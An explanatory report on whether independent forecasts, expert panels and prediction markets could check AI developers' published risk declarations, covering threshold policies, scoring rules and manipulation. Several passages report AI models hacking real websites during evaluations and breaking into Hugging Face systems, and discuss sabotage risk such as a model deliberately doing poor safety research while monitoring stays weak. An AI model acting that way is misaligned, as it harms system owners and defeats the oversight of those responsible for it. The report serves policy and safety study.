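# Independent forecasts as an audit of AI developers' self-reported risk levels

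## What AI developers declare about risk, and what forecasters could check

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish their conclusions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do this under a policy they wrote themselves. The policies describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In this report, a declaration is a developer's published statement that a model has reached, has not reached, or may have reached a threshold, or that the risk from its models is at some level, such as "low".

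Outsiders can seldom repeat the work behind AI developers' statements about risk. One proposal is to check these statements using forecasting, the practice of assigning probabilities to future events and later scoring them against what happened. People with no stake in the developer would make their own estimates, and a wide gap between those estimates and the developer's statement would be a reason to look closer. Whether this could work depends on what the statement claims and who contributed to it.

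### From test to declaration

A single company carries out nearly every step, from writing the threshold to designing and running the tests, judging the results and publishing the verdict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets the procedure for a risk report, in which the company argues every three to six months how much risk its models pose with their safeguards in place. Staff experts assess the risk and draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board, normally receive the report after that decision. They must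 approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and discloses that each redaction exists.

Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trustees can also ask for a review, but they did not ask for one of the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has invited some scrutiny voluntarily. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

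### The thresholds in late 2026

The companies' biological thresholds resemble one another. Anthropic has two. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the specialists, a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, which is close to Anthropic's lower threshold. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the biological threshold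 if its help to people with modest resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale, so applying the threshold requires an estimate of harm.

Developers differ on cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, again defined in terms of added harm, but Anthropic has none. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, noted that the February 2026 rewrite dropped all reference to cyber operations without explanation; earlier versions had listed them only as a capability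 under assessment. Yet Anthropic's proposals for legislation include offensive cyber operations among four risks that developers should have to test for. If the two companies had models with the same hacking ability, OpenAI might therefore declare that its model had reached a cyber threshold, while Anthropic would have no such threshold to apply.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automation is a plausible main cause. In the example the company uses to define doubling, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, two years' growth in one. The baseline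 is the speed of progress without significant help from AI, which nobody can still observe at a company where AI writes most of the code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was making its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. OpenAI sets its High level at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and its Critical level at fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for speeding research up and for automating it.

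The consequences of declaring a risk level vary as much as the thresholds do. At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic applies ASL-3, one of its safety levels, each of which ties a capability threshold to required safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related help, checks on users who want exemptions, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Most of the stronger measures at higher thresholds are now recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. OpenAI requires security controls for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and safeguards against misuse before it releases them outside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response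 to a Critical rating.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. This was a precautionary declaration, which a developer makes when it has no evidence that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot rule it out. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used. Only some of this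 was due to the declaration, since OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework.

### What "low" means

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk show how little a developer can commit itself to by declaring a risk level. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its makers would reject, for instance by tampering with safety research. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of catastrophe from such sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In April, in its risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no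 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card, or technical description, of its later model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the new rating and attributed it to "increased uncertainty".

None of these words comes with a probability or a period of time. Anthropic's (2026) web page on changes to its policy describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the ratings in the February summary are purely verbal. The company's discussion of sabotage comes closest to a number when it describes the size of the danger, which it took to be actions that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It described the likelihood of such actions only in words. Its experts listed eight routes by which sabotage could lead to disaster and graded the obstacles on each as strong, moderate or weak. On the route where a model deliberately does poor safety research,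 they graded the model's apparent lack of any inclination to do so as a strong obstacle and monitoring as a weak one. The overall rating is their judgement of all eight routes.

The August report has a more formal argument. In thezvi's account, Anthropic splits misalignment into three types: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and confined to particular contexts. It then treats the total risk as a sum over the types,

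R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃,

where p is the probability that the type occurs, h the expected harm if it does, and u the share of that harm which safeguards fail to stop. The formula calls for numbers and Anthropic fills it with phrases. Unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to deal with it. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance with a fifth of the harm getting through, which multiplies to 0.2%. Another might take it as 5% and two-fifths, which gives 2%. Both have read the words fairly and they differ tenfold before anyone has put a figure on the harm. The formal argument in fact pointed to "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of the argument.

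Anthropic has also used its risk labels inconsistently. Its February summary rated three of four risks "very low" and the fourth "low" with substantial uncertainty, then described all four as low. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low". The difference between those two ratings is the same one that made headlines in August. A forecaster who wanted to dispute a "low" rating would have to decide what "low" meant before choosing a number to compare with it.

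### Reasons to declare too little, or too much

Safeguards take money and time, so a developer that must add them on reaching a threshold has a reason not to find that it has reached one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, since higher thresholds under the old policy would have brought very costly measures or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research-automation threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The verdict may have been right, but it was a close call made by the company that would have borne the burden of the opposite verdict.

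The rewrite attached fewer burdensome duties to the higher thresholds, so Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed one. Anthropic still makes that judgement itself, and Williams and Freund conclude that it will in effect be "grading its own homework". Thezvi expects developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is plainly dangerous but technically below the line.

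Developers also have reasons to sound alarming. People who think a model is dangerous are likely to think it is powerful too, which may attract customers and investors. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026), from the news aggregator Improve the News, set out the cynical view that Anthropic warned for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then released it to the public, when the company had a confidential stock-market filing and a valuation of $965 billion. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September that Anthropic was planning to go public in the autumn, just as the company published a long account of how people had misused its models. Anthropic also wants a law requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency, and evidence of danger helps to make the case for it.

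All of this is evidence of motive, and it is weaker than the evidence for the opposite motive, where the company itself described the incentive. A stock-market listing also gives a company reason to reassure. OpenAI's declaration about Astra came with halted work and a large computing bill, an expensive way to get attention. Because companies have motives both to overstate and to understate risk, an outsider cannot correct a declaration by shifting it a fixed amount in one direction.

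Developers can argue that only they are in a position to judge the risk, because they hold the test results, the records of how models behave in daily use and the models themselves. The most capable system covered by Anthropic's August rating was "Model 2", which the company does not plan to release. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and no outsider could have run that test without an invitation. Some evidence is also unsafe to publish, because a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen, or of how its filters fail, would help an attacker. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for public safety, legal reasons, privacy and trade secrets. The company does publish some information that embarrasses it. Thezvi, a severe critic of the August report's reasoning, credits the report with alarming disclosures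 that Anthropic had no duty to make.

Developers are well informed because they hold the evidence, but everyone else has to take their word for it. The cybersecurity incidents behind the August rating are an example. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which, according to thezvi, its models had hacked real websites during evaluations without the company noticing at the time. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents, and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the company's assurances while it withheld the logs.

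### What the law requires

The law requires more reporting by developers than checking by outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment that includes how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't have to hire an outside assessor. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their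 most capable models before release. They also agree to get an independent external evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's risk reports broadly match what California and the EU expect, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets both sets of rules. But California's SB 53 and Anthropic define "catastrophic" differently. SB 53 applies the word to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic's risk reports use it for existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A forecast of how likely an event is to meet SB 53's definition therefore can't be used to check Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk.

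### Declaration, capability and harm

Several kinds of forecaster could audit developers' self-reported risk levels. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus post questions about future events and pool their users' probability estimates. Expert panels gather estimates from specialists, for example in virology or computer security, often over several rounds in which members see each other's reasoning. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

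The declaration itself is the easiest thing to ask forecasters about. They could predict whether Anthropic's next risk report will put misalignment risk above "low", and anyone could check the answer by reading the report. But this is a forecast of the company's conduct, which depends partly on its incentives and its freedom to reword a threshold. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to play down a danger should predict a mild rating and will be right if it does, so these forecasts can be accurate even if every declaration is wrong.

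A capability forecast concerns what a model can do, regardless of what its developer publishes. For example, it might address whether Astra could break into many hardened systems unaided in August 2026. Such a forecast remains an opinion unless someone tests it, which requires access to the model, skilled testers and agreed definitions of words like "many" and "hardened".

The public cares most about harm, which depends on much more than the model: safeguards, who attacks and how competently, and luck. Harm is also rare, so one year without it does little to distinguish one level of risk from another. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the yearly chance of one is 1%, and 99.99% if the chance is 0.01%. The sabotage that Anthropic rates would also do most of its damage later, by corrupting research or the training of future models.

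A forecaster who is right about one of these targets can still be wrong about the others. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company later raised that rating to "low" because its filters had not been running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A forecaster could have predicted the February rating and measured the models' knowledge of biology exactly, and still have underestimated the danger, because nobody outside the company knew that the filters were off for those conversations.

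## What a forecast needs before it can test a declaration

An outsider's probability should count against a developer's declaration only if we have some reason to trust the outsider. Forecasters usually earn trust through a track record, and meteorologists worked out decades ago how to score one. For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding questions whose answers will be known soon enough and can be checked without relying on the developer's word.

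### Scoring a probability

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters judged by a bad rule would study the rule instead of the weather and state something other than what they believed. His remedy, now called the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 30% to an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09. (Brier's original formula added the matching gap for "no", so its values are double the modern ones.)

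A forecaster does best on this score by being honest. Suppose she believes the probability is q and states p. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her statement has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30% and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 10%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating something other than their belief, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score for any other statement. Many sensible-looking rules aren't proper. If the Brier score used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, someone who believed 30% would expect 0.42 by saying 30% and only 0.30 by saying zero. A panel scored that way would have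 reason to report 0% for every risk it believed was below 50%.

The proof assumes that forecasters care about their average score. A contest that pays only the top few places tempts them to gamble on extreme numbers, because the winner is often someone who was overconfident and lucky.

Forecasters also need to distinguish high-risk models from low-risk ones. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, doesn't guarantee this. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the modern Brier scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones and scored about 0.10. A panel that gave every new AI model the same average chance of crossing a threshold could likewise be well calibrated without helping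 to identify which models are more likely to cross it.

Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. Comparing a panel's accuracy with a developer's would therefore require the developer to state probabilities for the same questions. A rating of "low" can't be given a Brier score, so even if outside forecasters built up an excellent record, there would be no developer record to compare it with.

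### Who settles the question

Every forecast question needs a stated rule and a named source for settling it. For questions about AI risk, the developer's own report is convenient because it is public, dated and quick to check, and forecasting platforms have used such reports to settle questions. But a question settled this way is about the developer's conduct rather than the risk itself.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model has a 60% chance of crossing a biological threshold. She also thinks the developer would declare a crossing only half the time and would never declare a false one, so she puts the probability of a declaration at 30%. If the question resolves on the declaration, she should answer 30%. Answering 60%, her actual view of the model, would add a penalty of (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 to her expected Brier score. Proper scoring makes the problem worse because it rewards her for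 predicting what the company will publish instead of reporting her view of the model.

### Pairing a declaration with a test

One remedy is to ask two questions about the same model with the same deadline, and let the developer settle only one of them. Forecasters might estimate the chance that the model will pass a named test run by an outside group, where a pass means that it shows the dangerous ability, and separately the chance that the developer will declare that the model has reached the threshold. Say they put 70% on a pass and 20% on a declaration. Even if every declaration came with a pass, declarations could account for only 20 of those 70 percentage points, so

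P(pass without declaration) ≥ 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

The probability could be as high as 70%, if passes and declarations never coincided. Calculating the lower limit doesn't require an estimate of how the two events are linked. Organisers can also check forecasters' consistency by asking for the probability of the combined event directly. Anyone who answers 70%, 20% and then 35% has made a mistake, because the third answer is below the lower limit of 50%.

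A gap like this means that forecasters expect the test and the declaration to give different results, which can happen for several reasons besides a developer hiding something. The test may be a poor measure of the threshold, such as a written virology exam when the threshold concerns what a novice could make. The declaration may also be late, since Anthropic's risk reports are months apart and a model could pass a test in May but not appear in a report until September. Repeating the declaration question with a deadline a year later would help distinguish a late declaration from one that never comes. The developer may also have reworded the threshold in the meantime.

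The forecast for a declaration can also be higher than the forecast for a pass, since a developer may make a declaration as a precaution, as OpenAI did about Astra. If forecasters put 60% on a declaration and 20% on a pass, the chance of a declaration without a pass is at least 40%, and the most likely explanation may be that the developer is careful.

Much of the ambiguity would disappear if the developer named in advance a result on an outside group's test that it would accept as showing that a model had crossed the threshold. If a model then achieved that result and the developer made no declaration, the developer would need to explain why. The outside group would still need access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release.

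### Why harm comes too late to score

Paired questions deal with capability. A question about the likelihood of harm can have a clear resolution and still be useless because the answer takes too long to arrive.

Take two forecasters who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% and 1.5%, figures that both come from an expert panel's estimates of biological risk. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.7% according to one and 98.5% according to the other, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. After n quiet years it is (0.997/0.985)ⁿ. A ratio of 20 would take someone who started out undecided between the two figures to about 95% confidence in the lower one. To reach it takes

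n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247 years

without a catastrophe. Ten quiet years give a ratio of 1.13, which should hardly move anyone.

Even a catastrophe would be real evidence for the higher figure but far from proof, since it is only five times as likely at 1.5% a year as at 0.3%. In Brier scores, the forecaster who said 0.3% does better than her rival by about 0.0002 in each year without a catastrophe and worse by about 0.024 in a year with one. A single catastrophe would therefore cancel about 110 years of slightly better scores, even if 0.3% was the correct probability and the world was unlucky.

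Watching ten developers at once would shorten the wait to about 25 years if their risks were equal and independent. But their risks aren't independent, because they face the same attackers and use similar methods. They also replace their models every few months, so the risk would not stay constant for 25 years. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Several groups have tried to find proxies anyway.

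### Earlier events as stand-ins

The most natural substitute for the harm itself is a related event that would come sooner. For AI developers, this might be a serious computer break-in by a model, or a public demonstration that someone has bypassed the filters on weapons-related help. Forecasters can predict such events and be scored within a year or two, but it is hard to know how much an early event reveals about the later harm.

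In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how informative a forecasting question is. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolutions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their view. A question has a high "value of information" if its answer is uncertain and would shift opinion a lot. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

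They started from a very low base, though. The best platform question that McCaslin and colleagues compared achieved 0.28% of the maximum possible value. An interview question about AI systems depriving many people of money, movement or the vote by 2030 achieved 3.55%. The best question overall, about large-scale deaths caused by AI, achieved 6.34% but doesn't resolve until 2050. These ratings also rest on how eight people said they would revise their views, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve.

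Some short-range questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament have now resolved, providing another check on forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The two groups had disagreed about long-run risk, and their similar accuracy on these questions gives no reason to prefer either group's long-run forecasts.

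Experts and superforecasters did differ on AI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. This is a reason to somewhat discount generalists' forecasts of what a model will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about their estimates of harm.

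### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without using the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, she can best match their median by doing the same.

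A forecaster could also match the others without working hard. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, or all copy the first figure from a web search, and none of them would gain by switching alone. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know it, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. This is plausible for forecasters who value their reputations, but the scoring formula does not guarantee it.

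An experiment in June 2021 tested the method on questions that did have answers. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for bonuses based on Brier scores, another for bonuses based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win only by lottery. The median score on the main measure, where lower is better, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each person's forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). So people seem to try about as hard when they are scored against other forecasters. However, the questions all resolved within four weeks, and the method is meant for questions that never will.

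Their other study came closer to that use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But when Karger and colleagues pooled the teams' forecasts, the median was too low for both 2020 and 2021. It was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by the end of September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

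In an audit of AI developers, private information would be the worst problem. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't know will score better if she leaves it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That helps when the fact is in an obscure foreign-language article, but not when it is a test result kept inside a company. Nobody on the other team could find that result, so an engineer who had seen it would still score better by ignoring it.

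*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring rule that can reward people who dissent. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than the group predicted score above zero. Suppose 30% of a group of virologists judge that a model could significantly help a novice, and the group had predicted 15%. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, although "no" is the majority view. Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

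That would be useful on a panel whose members might hesitate to contradict their colleagues or a large company. But it only ensures that members answer sincerely. If most of the virologists make the same mistake, those who make it can still score well.

Another option is a resolution council, a panel that judges questions no public source can settle, such as whether a model "significantly helps" people with basic training. Its members can weigh conflicting tests and, if the developer agrees, read confidential results. The council doesn't have to rule on every question. If the organisers randomly select one in ten after the forecasts are in, forecasters still do best by stating their actual beliefs on all of them, because they can't tell which will count.

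Forecasters are then predicting what the council will say. This is better than predicting what the developer will say to the extent that council members are independent of the developer and know more than the forecasters. They could meet both conditions when ruling on capability. But they would know little that a good forecaster doesn't about the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so their ruling on that would be another estimate.

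### Warnings that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast may change the outcome it predicts, an effect called reflexivity, and this can make a correct warning look wrong. Suppose forecasters put 40% on a serious incident with a new model within a year. The developer responds by adding safeguards, the risk falls to 5%, and no incident occurs. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecasters get 0.16 and a rival who said 5% gets 0.0025, even though 40% was correct when they published it and their warning may have prevented an incident.

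Forecasters can't always make their forecasts accurate by allowing for the developer's reaction. For example, a developer might act only on forecasts of 20% or more, and its action might cut the risk from 40% to 5%. Any published forecast of 20% or more would then be too high, and any lower one would be too low, so no published forecast could be right. The forecasters could protect their scores by sealing their forecasts until the year was over, but then nobody would get the warning in time.

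A better defence is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Forecasters might estimate the chance of an incident if the developer adds no safeguards. If the developer adds them, the organisers cancel the question and no one's record suffers. But the most important forecasts would then often go unscored, because the organisers would cancel the question whenever a warning led the developer to add safeguards.

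Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal claims. Karger and colleagues explain the difference with mask mandates. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster may rightly expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is convinced that masks save lives.

The same thing can happen with AI safeguards. Imagine that half of all new models are dangerous, and that developers put strong safeguards on 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Without safeguards, the chance of an incident is 10% for a dangerous model and 1% for a harmless one, and safeguards cut both by 60%, to 4% and 0.4%. An accurate forecaster would then give these figures:

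- with safeguards: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 3.64%
- without safeguards: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Models with safeguards have nearly twice the risk of models without them, because developers chose to protect the dangerous ones. Someone who used the two forecasts to judge safeguards would conclude that safeguards do harm.

Karger and colleagues would instead have forecasters assume that a measure takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged. A regulator needs to know the effect of the measure, but no event can show whether a forecast of it was right. The developer either adds the safeguards or doesn't, and nobody sees the alternative, so forecasters would again have to be scored against one another.

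### Moving the price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. If newspapers quote that price as the chance of an accident, a developer about to list its shares might pay to lower it, and a critic might pay to raise it.

Moving the price is cheap in a small market. On Manifold, a platform with thousands of user-made markets, an automated dealer holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. It charges n/(n + y) per share for a small purchase of "yes" and keeps the product y × n constant after each trade. With 100 of each, the price is 50%. A buyer can move it to 55% by spending about 10.6 units, and gets about 20.1 shares that each pay one unit if the event happens. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 10.05 units, so she loses about half a unit on average. If the dealer held 10,000 of each, the same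 move would cost a hundred times as much.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, which averaged 27 traders each. For each market, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week and still 5.6 points after 60 days.

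Rasooly and Rozzi argue that prices don't fully recover from a push because traders treat the price as information. When a price rises, some traders assume that the buyer knows something, so they don't trade it all the way back. Traders reversed 47% of the push within a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where they could look up a second estimate, compared with 23% in other markets. The difference is only weakly significant, but it fits the explanation, and organisers of an audit could respond by running the same questions on several platforms. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by only 5 points, however, and they suspect that much larger pushes might look implausible and fade faster.

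The economist Robin Hanson thinks manipulators should make prices more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators* he compares them to noise traders, people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what a contract is worth. Informed traders can profit by trading against them, so manipulation attracts informed traders, who correct the price. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this with other traders who are unsure what price the manipulator wants. The average of the manipulator's possible targets doesn't affect the price, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate by making it more profitable to be informed.

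Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether manipulators can mislead people who watch a prediction market. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders earned a bonus for misleading observers who saw only the prices. The traders tried, but the observers' predictions were no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) then tested conditions that strongly favored the manipulator. Eight traders each received a clue about which of two events would occur, and each clue was right two times in three. The manipulator knew the answer, held a third of the money in the market, and earned money only by misleading the observers.

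The average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that pooling all the clues would have produced when there were no manipulators, but only 0.02 in the session with them. In that session, inexperienced observers bet against the truth more often than with it. The manipulators made a trading profit in nearly 70% of their rounds, so the prospect of losses would not have deterred them. The outstanding offers to buy and sell still held some information, and the observers who used it earned the most.

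Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind and deliberately designed the experiment to favor the manipulator. But their manipulator closely resembles an AI developer trading in a small market about its own model. Such a developer would be richer and better informed than the other traders, and would not mind losing a few thousand dollars. Hanson's argument also depends on informed traders being free to enter the market and profit by trading against the manipulator. Most people who know what an unreleased model can do work for its developer, and insider trading has its own problems.

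Conditional markets are even easier to distort. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that bets on an option are void if nobody chooses it. A developer that wanted to release a model early could therefore place bets that make waiting look worse, release the model, and lose no money on those bets.

Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even when no manipulation has occurred. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which participants acting as managers made too little use of the information in prices when there were manipulators in the market. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation and there was none. A developer that disliked a market's estimate of its risk might therefore get regulators to discount it without trading, by persuading them that its critics had manipulated the market.

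## The accuracy of official threat-alert systems

Governments were announcing risk levels based on secret evidence long before AI developers did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Britain set up scales for the danger of terrorism, and officials raised or lowered the level based on intelligence. Like a developer's "low" or "very low", these levels were words without probabilities, and they concerned rare events. Researchers have scored the accuracy of some of intelligence agencies' more ordinary forecasts, and have compared a few of them with forecasts by outsiders.

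### The American colour code

The US Homeland Security Advisory System began in March 2002 with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to *Homeland Security* (2004), testimony from Congress's auditors at GAO, the secretary of homeland security used intelligence and consulted members of the White House's Homeland Security Council to decide whether to raise the national level.

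The national level was orange for about 93 days out of 3,300, or less than 3% of the time, and yellow for the rest. The department raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for 10 to 30 days each time, then left it at yellow until the system ended in April 2011. It never used green or blue, and it used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives.

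A scale that hardly changes can't distinguish dangerous periods from safe ones. DHS set separate levels for some industries, but these could also go years without changing. The department's web page, *Homeland Security Advisory System*, shows the airlines still at orange in November 2010, more than four years after the liquid-explosives plot. The airlines were on high alert when a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, but they had also been on high alert for the previous 1,200 or so days, when there were no such attempts.

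The record is too short to support either the system's defenders or its critics. No major attack came during the 93 orange days, but if serious attempts came about once a year regardless of the colour, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 78%. The absence of an attack therefore does not show that the department was raising false alarms.

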